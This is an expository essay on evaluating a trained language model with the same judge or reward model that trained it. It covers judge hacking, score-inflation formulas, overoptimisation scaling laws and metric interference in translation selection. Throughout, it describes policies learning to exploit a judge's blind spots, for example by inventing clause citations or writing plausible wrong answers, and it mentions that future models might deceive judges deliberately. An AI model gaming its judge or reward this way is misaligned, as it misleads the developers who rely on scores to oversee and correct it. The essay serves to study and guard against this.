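# When a policy can be evaluated with the judge that trained it

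## What a score from the training judge can show

A language model first learns by imitating large amounts of text. Its developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-reward ones more likely. Where an answer key exists, a simple program can assign the rewards. Most of the work that people want from a language model has no answer key, so developers use a second program to score the answers, very often another language model with instructions on what to look for. The model in training is the *policy*, and whatever scores its answers is the *judge*.

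Suppose an online shop trains a model, the policy, to answer customers' questions about returns. The developers give each question and answer to a second language model, which judges whether the answer is correct. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. After some weeks of training, the developers run the same judge on the policy's answers to new questions. It accepts 80 per cent of them, up from 65 per cent, and the developers announce a 15-point improvement. The second model is the *training judge*, because its verdicts served as the reward. The 80 per cent is a *circular score*, which is a score that a policy gets from its own training judge. The shop wants to know the policy's *true quality*, θ, which is the share of its answers that are in fact correct.

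The simplest form of this problem predates language models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with BM25, a formula for ranking documents against a search query. If a researcher defined the ten documents that BM25 ranks highest as the relevant ones, a search engine running on BM25 would score ten out of ten on every query, even if users found the results useless, so the score would not be a valid test. The shop's case is less extreme because its judge has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it is hard to say how much of the 15 points comes from that ability.

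### New questions, same scoring rule

The shop tested the policy on new questions, the usual guard against inflated results. A policy that has only memorised the answers to its training questions will fail this test, but one that has learned a style of answering the judge accepts can still pass. For example, if the shop's judge is too trusting of answers that cite a numbered clause of the returns rules, the policy can learn to cite clauses, including invented ones, and this will work as well on new questions as it did in training.

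Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, measured this on school mathematics, where the right answers are known. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on word problems, with rewards from judges that were given the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. On 200 problems kept out of training, one judge's acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while the share of right answers fell from 0.33 to 0.25. A stronger judge also accepted wrong solutions, including one from the larger policy that was correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

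### The pass rate and its two errors

For tasks with right and wrong answers, two numbers describe how a judge behaves on a given set of answers. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Every accepted answer is either right and accepted, which happens with frequency θ·TPR, or wrong and accepted, with frequency (1 − θ)·FPR. The judge's pass rate p is the sum:

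p = θ·TPR + (1 − θ)·FPR

Subtracting θ gives the *inflation*, the amount by which the score exceeds the truth:

p − θ = (1 − θ)·FPR − θ·(1 − TPR)

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the gap in this form, with one term for each kind of mistake the judge can make. Accepting wrong answers raises the score, and rejecting right answers lowers it. Since FPR cannot exceed 1, the inflation cannot exceed 1 − θ, so the score of a policy that is right 95 per cent of the time can be inflated by at most five points. But using this limit requires knowing θ from a source other than the score.

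Collecting the terms in θ turns the first formula into a straight line, p = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·θ. Its slope, TPR − FPR, is the judge's *discrimination*. A perfect judge has a slope of 1. At a slope of 0, the judge passes the same share of answers however many of them are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same line and shows that an imperfect judge overstates weak policies and understates strong ones. The crossover, where p equals θ, is at θ = FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR).

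Suppose that before training the policy is right 60 per cent of the time, and the shop's judge accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. The pass rate is then 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.65. After training it is 0.80, and several different changes could have produced that rise.

| | θ | TPR | FPR | Score p | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
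| More right answers | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Equally many right answers, more convincing wrong ones | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Fewer right answers, still more convincing wrong ones | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | +0.30 |

In the second row customers are much better off, and the score even understates their gain, since 20 points of quality appear as 15. In the third they are no better off, and in the last they are worse off. The shop sees 0.80 in each case and cannot tell from the score which of them it is in. (TPR could also rise, if the policy learned to word its right answers more clearly, but there is little room for that here: a judge that accepted every right answer and was otherwise unchanged would give 0.68.)

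FPR can change during training even when the judge is frozen. The judge still gives the same answer the same verdict, or nearly so, but FPR is an average over the wrong answers the policy writes, and training changes which ones it writes. If a judge accepts 5 per cent of clumsy wrong answers and 80 per cent of plausible ones, and 20 per cent of the policy's wrong answers are plausible, FPR is 0.20. If training raises that share to 70 per cent, FPR rises to 0.575. TPR and FPR therefore depend on both the judge and the policy, so rates measured before training may not hold for the trained policy.

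The training algorithm gives a wrong answer that the judge accepts the same reward as a right answer that the judge accepts. Wang used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method in which the policy writes several answers to one question (eight, in Wang's runs) and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group average. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and the judge accepts two. Those two score above the average, so the update makes answers like them more likely.

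### When a gain counts as evidence

A rise in the score is evidence of a rise in quality to the extent that one would expect it if quality had risen and would not expect it otherwise. The likelihood ratio makes this exact. For the shop it is

Λ = Pr(the score gains 15 points, if quality rose) ÷ Pr(the score gains 15 points, if quality did not rise)

By Bayes's theorem, the odds that quality rose, given the score, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Some philosophers and statisticians use only the ratio and leave out prior odds, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* calls likelihoodism. Bayesians and likelihoodists agree that an observation with a ratio of 1 favours neither hypothesis.

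Suppose first that the shop had trained its policy on answers written by its own staff and used the judge only afterwards, as a test. If quality rose, the probability of a gain of about 15 points might be 0.60. If quality did not rise, such a gain would require a lucky draw of questions or an accidental change of style that raised the judge's scores, with a probability of, say, 0.02. The ratio of these probabilities is 30, so someone who began at even odds should be about 97 per cent sure, after seeing the gain, that the policy got better.

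When the judge also supplies the reward, training makes a large gain in score more likely whether or not quality rose, because the algorithm searches for large gains. If the probability of a large gain is 0.95 when quality rose and 0.90 when it did not, the ratio is about 1.06, and seeing a large gain raises the probability that quality rose from 50 to 51 per cent. All these figures are invented, but the fall in the ratio follows from the set-up, because the first probability cannot exceed 1 while the second rises as training gets better at raising the score by any means available. An optimiser that always succeeded would bring both probabilities, and so their ratio, to 1.

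*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes this argument for science in general, saying that the strength of evidence depends on how likely the result would be if the claim were false. Its example is the reconstruction of images from brain activity. A modern image generator produces realistic pictures whether or not the brain recording contributes anything. Kamitani and Shirakawa assume that the probability of a realistic picture is 0.95 if the recording contributes and 0.90 if it doesn't, so realism is very weak evidence. Testing whether the same picture identifies the true image among a hundred candidates can raise the ratio of the two probabilities to about 90. They compare judges inside a training loop to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce fakes and another learns to detect them. At the theoretical optimum, the fakes match the real data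 and the detector does no better than chance. Kamitani and Shirakawa say the comparison holds in the limit, for a judge whose verdict depends only on the output that the policy controls. Short of the limit, the evidence weakens as training continues, but it may do so slowly.

Wang's experiments give a rough estimate of the denominator, the chance that the judge's score rises without a real gain in quality. In that set-up, a rise was close to certain even without a clear gain. Judge acceptance on the held-out problems rose in all eleven pairings of policy and judge for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on those problems never rose by more than 0.04 during training in any of the twelve pairings. With 200 problems the standard error is about 0.035, so the experiments could have missed small real gains. A policy that could not have improved under any reward would also produce this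 pattern. Wang checked for this by repeating the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger policy gained about 5 points, so it did have room to improve, while the smaller one showed no detectable gain.

A bigger test set does not solve the problem with the ratio. Going from 200 questions to 20,000 cuts the sampling error in p by a factor of ten. The shop would then know to within a fraction of a percentage point that its judge accepts 80 per cent of the answers, but it would learn nothing more about which row of the table applies to it.

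### Level, improvement and rank

People draw three different conclusions from a judge's scores, and each puts its own demand on the inflation.

A claim about *level* ("the assistant is right 80 per cent of the time") requires the inflation to be close to zero or of known size. A claim of *improvement* over an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved before or during training) requires less. The true gain equals the gain in score minus the growth in inflation, so any error common to both checkpoints cancels. If TPR and FPR stay constant and TPR exceeds FPR, the direction of the change is right even when both scores are badly off. However, training on the judge tends to change FPR between checkpoints.

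A claim of *rank* against other models requires the inflation to be about equal for all of them. Circularity does the most damage to this kind of claim, because only one of the models has trained on the judge. In the third row of the table, the shop's policy is right 60 per cent of the time and scores 0.80. If a rival that never trained on this judge is right 75 per cent of the time, and the judge has its original error rates on the rival's answers, the rival scores 0.76. It therefore ranks below a policy that is right 15 percentage points less often.

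All three claims appear together in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions drawn from scientific and technical documents. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, saw the source passage and graded each answer against a checklist of weighted criteria, while the policy saw only the question. On held-out questions, the same judge's average score rose from 26.1 to 71.7 per cent. (A graded score has no simple TPR or FPR, but a policy can inflate it in the same way, criterion by criterion.) The trained model also outscored several larger ones, none of which had trained against this judge, as far as the comparison shows. Training and held-out scores stayed close together, which Bhattarai and colleagues take as a sign that the gains were not confined to the training questions.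 That is a fair reading, but they concede that held-out reward from the same judge family does not rule out that the policy learned to exploit the judge.

They also ran four tests with fixed answers. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 2.8 on the harder MATH, and 8.7 and 8.1 on two versions of GPQA (difficult science questions). These gains come from a single run, but they support a claim of improvement because the judge did not mark the answers. They don't show how much of the 45-point rise was real, since the tests cover different tasks from the one the judge graded. The only evidence for the level of 71.7 per cent and for the ranking is the judge's own scoring.

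Using a judge to improve a system can produce a real improvement while making the judge's scores less reliable. Dietz and colleagues took 60 systems from a search-engine competition and reordered each system's results by the grades of Umbrela, a language-model judge of relevance. Human assessors found the reordered results better. But when Umbrela graded those results, its scores for the best systems were far higher than the assessors' scores. Its ranking of two systems also differed from the assessors' in 18 per cent of pairs, up from about 8 per cent before the reordering.

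### Four reasons to trust the score anyway

The simplest remedy is to test with a different judge. *MedAD-R1* (2026), a paper on finding anomalies in medical images, takes its training reward from one medical model. Its reported consistency scores come from a panel of three models from other families, because a policy may adapt to the preferences of the evaluator it trained against. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) likewise describes training with an 8-billion-parameter judge and testing with a 32-billion-parameter one that played no part in the reward. But developers have good reason to train with the best judge they have, which leaves only worse judges for the test. So the circular score stays in use, and its users defend it in four ways. Each defence amounts to a claim that the FPR is low and will stay low, that it has not had time to change, or that somebody has measured it.

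One defence is that the judge is far more capable than the policy. A judge that can solve the problem itself has the right answer to compare with the policy's, and a weak policy will seldom make an error subtle enough for the judge to miss. This defence depends on the *capability gap*, the judge's lead over the policy at the task itself. Wang calls it the gap account and takes it to predict that, with a wider gap, training will fool the judge later and to a lesser extent.

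Another is that checking is easier than producing. Solving a sudoku takes effort, but checking a finished grid is quick and takes no skill. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes the same asymmetry in many other tasks. Where this *verification gap* is wide, a judge no more capable than the policy can still catch its mistakes. The extreme case is a program that checks formal proofs. As Kamitani and Shirakawa point out, acceptance by a sound checker logically entails the formal statement, so the FPR for that statement is zero. The pass rate is then θ·TPR, which is at most θ.

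Developers also defend these scores by saying that they optimised only lightly. If the judge's blind spots lie among answers that the starting policy rarely wrote, a policy that has changed only a little will still rarely write them, and the judge's original error rates should roughly hold. The usual measure of *optimisation pressure* is the KL divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The risk at high pressure is overoptimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

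The last defence is a *ground-truth check*, which measures how often the judge agrees with labels for a sample of answers. The labels come from people or another source that the policy did not train on and the judge does not see. The practical guide *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025) recommends this check for the related case in which one model both does the work and grades it. It considers that arrangement usually fine, so long as the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones at high rates on held-out human labels. On this view, the judge's origin and its role in training do not matter once its error rates are known. Those rates can also be used to solve the pass-rate formula for θ and correct the score, as Lee and colleagues do.

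## Limited optimisation: reward models scored against a stand-in for truth

The defence from light optimisation depends on knowing how far training can move a policy before the judge's score stops tracking the policy's quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their judges were *reward models*, language models that output a single number for an answer. Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The model learns to give that answer the higher number.

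Tracking a policy's real quality throughout optimisation, for many reward models, would have been too expensive with human judges because they would have had to compare an enormous number of answers. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold judge*. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as the better one. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of those labels. These models then served as training judges for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and the gold judge scored the results. All scores are relative to the starting policy, whose average is zero.

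One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A training judge with 12 million parameters scored n answers, and the highest-scoring one was selected. With ten answers, this was "A sponge", which the gold judge scored at 0.48. With a hundred, it was an answer about a tornado. The training judge's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold judge therefore scored the pothole above the sponge, the correct answer, so its scores are not the truth either. Results for single questions are noisy like this, and the regularities appear only in averages over many questions.

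### Measuring the distance

Gao and colleagues plotted both scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀ to the optimised policy π:

KL = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) ÷ π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all answers y to a question, and the result is averaged over questions. If the optimised policy drops answers that held half of the starting policy's probability and makes each of the others twice as likely, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

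For best-of-n selection, a short calculation gives the usual value. Rank all answers by the judge's score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For a single sample from the starting policy, u is uniform, with density 1. The best of n samples lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between the two densities is

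∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.19 nats for best-of-2, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10 for best-of-60,000.

Many papers treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The true KL divergence can be much lower when answers repeat. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the judge prefers one. Selection can at most make that output certain, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long free-form answers, which seldom repeat, the formula is close to the true value as long as n is not too large.

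### The two curves

As optimisation went on, the training judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score as a function of d = √KL, using one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning. Each curve has constants α and β, which differ between the two methods and from one judge to another. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

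| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β ln d |
| Peak at | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Back to the starting level at | d = α/β, or 4 times the peak's KL | d = e^(α/β), or about 7.4 times the peak's KL |

Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error, without a theory behind them. They chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The slope of the reinforcement learning curve becomes infinite as d approaches zero, which is where light optimisation happens. Gao and colleagues say the curve probably fails there, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

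The same curve has since appeared in training without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, which adjust the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They used GPT-4's verdicts on the policy's summaries as the stand-in for truth. Performance again rose and then fell, and with loose limits on KL it was often best after a quarter of a pass through the data. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the curve's exact shape.

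What happens before the peak matters most for the defence. The training judge's score grew roughly in a straight line in d, and from the start it was steeper than the gold score. Write it as a·d, with a larger than α. For best-of-n, the inflation is then

(a − α)d + βd²

The gap between the reported and real gains starts to grow with the first bit of optimisation. At the peak, where d = α/(2β), the real gain is αd/2 and the reported gain is a·d, so less than half of the reported gain is real. The straight line a·d is an approximation; Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the training judge's score. A policy stopped at the best possible moment therefore still has a badly inflated score, although the score correctly indicates that quality has risen since the start.

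The two terms have different causes. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for noise, and the share of any gain in score that reflects true quality is Var(quality) ÷ [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]. If the noise has half the variance of quality, two thirds of the gain is real at every level of optimisation. Such noise can never make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

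### What moves the peak

Larger training judges did better. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same across sizes and β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, so the peak came later and was higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size were barely better than chance. Training a judge on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

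Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

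where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The second term in the minimum has a simple origin. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data say nothing about any others, so the most a policy can do is pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The expected maximum of N normal draws grows only as √(2 ln N). Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

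Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They used each judge to select among as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest gold score that each judge could reach grew linearly with √(ln M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest judge. A linear fit to ln M was almost as good for that judge, at 0.990, but √(ln M) fitted the larger judges better. Linear fits to M and √M were far worse. The finding of slow growth is therefore secure, at least when selecting among sampled answers. They leave human preferences and actual training of the policy to future work.

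Developers commonly keep optimisation light with a *KL penalty*, which subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect on quality as stopping earlier, and did not steer the policy towards real improvements and away from the judge's blind spots. It did raise the training judge's score at a given divergence, which made that circular score more misleading for anyone who saw nothing else, since the score rose without any gain in quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

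If the penalty works like early stopping, a strong penalty should harm a policy that has not yet reached the peak. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report such a pattern in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write stories, using small language models as training judges and a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. Training used online DPO, in which the judge compares fresh pairs of answers from the current policy. The gold judge gave its highest ratings to stories from policies trained with the weakest of five penalties. Those policies had moved about 0.9 nats, compared with 0.06 under the strongest penalty. Raychev and colleagues decline to infer a safe limit from these figures, partly because only smoothed KL values remain.

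### A guarantee, and how soon it is empty

The fitted curves describe particular experiments. There is also a theorem that limits how fast any judge's error can grow, on one condition about the starting policy. Let the error of an answer be the judge's score minus its true quality, so that the average error is the inflation. The error is *σ-sub-Gaussian* if its extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. More exactly, for every number t, the average of e^(t·(error − mean error)) under the starting policy must be at most e^(t²σ²/2). Then, for any optimised policy,

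growth in inflation ≤ σ · √(2·KL)

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this for rewards, and the proof applies to errors unchanged. It rests on a standard inequality: the average of any function f under the optimised policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. Taking f = t·(error − mean error) gives

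t · (growth in inflation) ≤ KL + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2·KL)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives the result.

For the online shop's judge, both the score and the truth are 0 or 1, so the error is −1, 0 or 1. Like any quantity confined to an interval of length 2, the error is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1. For best-of-2, the usual formula gives a KL divergence of 0.193 nats, so inflation can grow by at most √0.386, or about 0.62. For best-of-4, the limit is already 1.13. But the inflation of a 0–1 score cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 1.13 rules nothing out for a judge whose score starts at or above the truth. To guarantee that inflation grows by less than five percentage points, the KL divergence would have to stay below 0.05²/2, or 0.00125 nats.

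The actual damage from best-of-n with this judge is much smaller. The shop's judge accepts 65 per cent of the starting policy's answers, and 88 per cent of the accepted ones are right. Selection can make accepted answers more frequent, but it cannot favour the right ones among them. As n grows, the score approaches 100 per cent and true quality climbs from 60 towards 88 per cent, so inflation rises from 5 points to at most about 12. Because the judge produces so many ties, the KL divergence stays below the value given by the usual formula and never exceeds ln(1/0.65), or 0.43 nats. Using this smaller divergence lowers the limit only to 0.93.

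Reinforcement learning can do more harm at a smaller distance. In the third row of the earlier table, where only the wrong answers changed, plausible ones went from 8 to 28 per cent of all answers, and clumsy ones from 32 to 12 per cent. If nothing else changed, the KL divergence is

0.28 · ln(0.28/0.08) + 0.12 · ln(0.12/0.32) ≈ 0.23 nats

That is barely more than the usual figure for best-of-2, and it is enough for an entirely false gain of 15 points. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods for this sort of reason. Some changes to a policy increase KL a lot without affecting either score, and a well-aimed change that adds little KL can alter behaviour a great deal. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it.

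### When errors have heavy tails

The theorem needs extreme errors to be very rare under the starting policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, without this condition, a policy can have both an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. This can happen when the judge's scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, meaning that the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx).

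A policy can raise its average score with little KL divergence by very occasionally producing vastly overrated answers. Suppose the probability that an answer's error exceeds x is 1/x³, for x above 1. Errors above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Now suppose a policy produces such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, so the quality of its other answers is unchanged. The extreme answers have an average error of 1.5 million, so the average score rises by about 1,500. The KL divergence is about 0.001 · ln(10⁻³/10⁻¹⁸), roughly 0.03 nats, which is much less than for best-of-2. This fails with an exponential tail, because extreme answers are so rare that producing them adds too much KL divergence.

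A judge whose scores have upper and lower limits, like the shop's, is safe from this. Reward models usually have no such limits, so Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open ones. On ordinary text from a chat model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of text that Starling overrates. Using the best string they found in 1 per cent of answers would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it does not exclude heavy tails, but it found no sign of them.

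Light tails do not explain why quality falls, though. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. But quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The likely reason is that errors and quality are not independent, and that the answers a judge overrates most tend to be bad. Mroueh derives a decline in the same way, by assuming that the judge's overestimate grows with distance from the starting policy.

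### Finding the point to stop

In these experiments, the training judge's score did move in the right direction under light optimisation. To rely on this, a developer needs to know where the gold score peaks. The training judge's score can't be used to find that peak, because it keeps rising in much the same way on both sides. Gao and colleagues found their peaks by looking at the gold score, and so did Aouad and colleagues, who picked the best n for each judge after seeing the gold scores. Their law describes how the KL budget should grow with the data, but the budget also depends on p, which nobody knows for a real set of questions.

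A limit carried over from an earlier project may not suit a new one, because α and β vary with the judge's size, its training data and the optimisation method. Setting the earlier limit also required measuring against something other than the training judge. The judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is no substitute for that measurement. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that wrote out their reasoning with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on pairs of human-written stories, at every size, but they trained the worse policy in seven of eight comparisons. Among successive versions of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 per cent.

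Retraining the judge is another way to postpone the decline. Suppose a developer divides the journey into k equal stages and trains a new judge on fresh comparisons at each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

which is higher than before by βd·ln k. Gao and colleagues expect this to break down when the stages become very short. It also does nothing about the part of the inflation that comes from ordinary noise, and it needs new labels at every stage, from people or from something else outside the loop. With such labels in hand, the developer could simply test the policy.

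The gold judge in these experiments is an easy way to get that outside view, but it misses some flaws itself. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94 per cent of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. When a different, larger model compared stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge, it chose those that the gold judge favoured in only 42 of 80 cases. A peak in the gold score is therefore an estimate of where quality peaks, and it may well come after quality has started to fall.

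### More capable policies

Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter judge. The larger policy did not appear to exploit the judge's weaknesses sooner. It started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both policies. A judge with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

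This result gives the defence some support. Both policies had at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smaller judge, yet rises in its score still reflected real improvement up to the peak. Light optimisation therefore does not seem to need a judge that is bigger than the policy. But the result also means that a given rise in score reflects less real improvement when the policy is better to begin with. If the inflation is the same and the real gain is smaller, a larger part of the reported gain is false.

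Later evidence on size is mixed. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, Raychev and colleagues found that the policy with 8 billion parameters reached its best gold rating at about step 130 of training, the one with 4 billion at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end, at about step 460. With a judge that gave only verdicts, the larger policies got higher ratings. The early peak does not contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured distance in KL divergence rather than steps, but it does mean that a limit on training time that suits a small policy can be too long for a large one. Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimised almost at once, and the one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it. However, they used DPO, in which the policy is also its own reward model, so we cannot tell from their comparison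 whether the larger policy or the larger judge made the difference.

None of these policies was trying to deceive its judge. Gao and colleagues say that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can. A policy that could predict its judge's mistakes might inflate its score more within the same KL divergence. Of the results here, only the sub-Gaussian limit holds however clever the policy is, but that limit is high. At 0.23 nats, it would have allowed a further 68 points of inflation, while the shop's policy had inflated its score by a further 15.

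## Machine translation and search: tuning a system to the metric that grades it

Machine translation and search have the human ratings that were too expensive for Gao and colleagues. Both fields hold regular contests in which people grade the entries, and researchers have compared those grades with the scores of automatic judges, which translation researchers call metrics. The optimisation in most of these comparisons is very light, because researchers use the metric only to pick among outputs that an unchanged model has already produced. Scoring the picked outputs with the same metric is still circular.

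### Selecting translations

Most modern translation metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings. Some of them compare a translation with a *reference*, a translation written by a person. Others, called quality-estimation (QE) metrics, see only the source text and the translation. With a QE metric, selection is plain best-of-n. A reference-based metric needs something to compare with, and a new sentence has no reference. *Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* gets round this by letting the samples serve as references for one another:

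1. The system samples n translations of the same sentence.
2. The metric scores each translation against each of the n samples, as if that sample were the reference.
3. The system averages these scores for each translation and outputs the one with the best average.

The winner is the sampled translation that the metric rates as closest to all the others. This works well against mistakes that appear in only a few samples, but a translation can still win if it contains a mistake that most of the samples share.

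*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested seventeen metrics as selectors. Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 128 translations of each sentence, in fourteen language pairs. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. The table gives average scores from four metrics. Lower is better for MetricX, which predicts an error score, and higher is better for the others. ChrF is a simpler metric that counts sequences of characters shared with the reference.

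| Translation selected by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 51.7 |

Translations score best on a neural metric when that metric was used to select them. Selecting with MetricX cuts the error it predicts by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on the other neural metrics also improve, which looks like independent confirmation, but the chrF score does not.

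Kovacs and colleagues then had people mark the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The same rater scored every version of a passage, on a scale from 0 (no errors) to 25. Selecting translations with a single neural metric generally brought no improvement over greedy decoding. In four cases, including MetricX on Chinese-to-English, the raters found the selected translations significantly worse, even though they had scored significantly better on other neural metrics. Only one person rated each translation, so individual comparisons are noisy, but an improvement close to the size shown by the metrics should have been visible.

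In one of the Chinese sentences, a seller tells a customer that a parcel hasn't been sent yet but can go out in the afternoon. The greedy translation got this right. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a version in which the seller did not have the item in stock. The rater gave that mistake 10 error points, while MetricX predicted an error of 0.26, lower than the 0.66 it predicted for the greedy version. MBR decoding with MetricX does not use the source sentence, and Kovacs and colleagues suspect that this lets fluent mistakes through. On Chinese user reviews, selection by MetricX reduced fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per passage but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36.

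Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. When they combined neural metrics with metrics that count characters or words, people rated the chosen translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding. This is probably because different metrics make different mistakes. For example, CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 both scored the out-of-stock version below the greedy one. But every metric in the ensemble was used for selection, so the developer has fewer independent metrics left for testing the translations.

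### Metrics that share their mistakes

Testing with a different metric failed here because the neural metrics have similar architectures and training data. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem *metric interference* and extend the term to related metrics not used in the tuning. They applied MBR decoding to 20 candidates from Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model. When they used COMET to select translations from English to Chinese, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4 and chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

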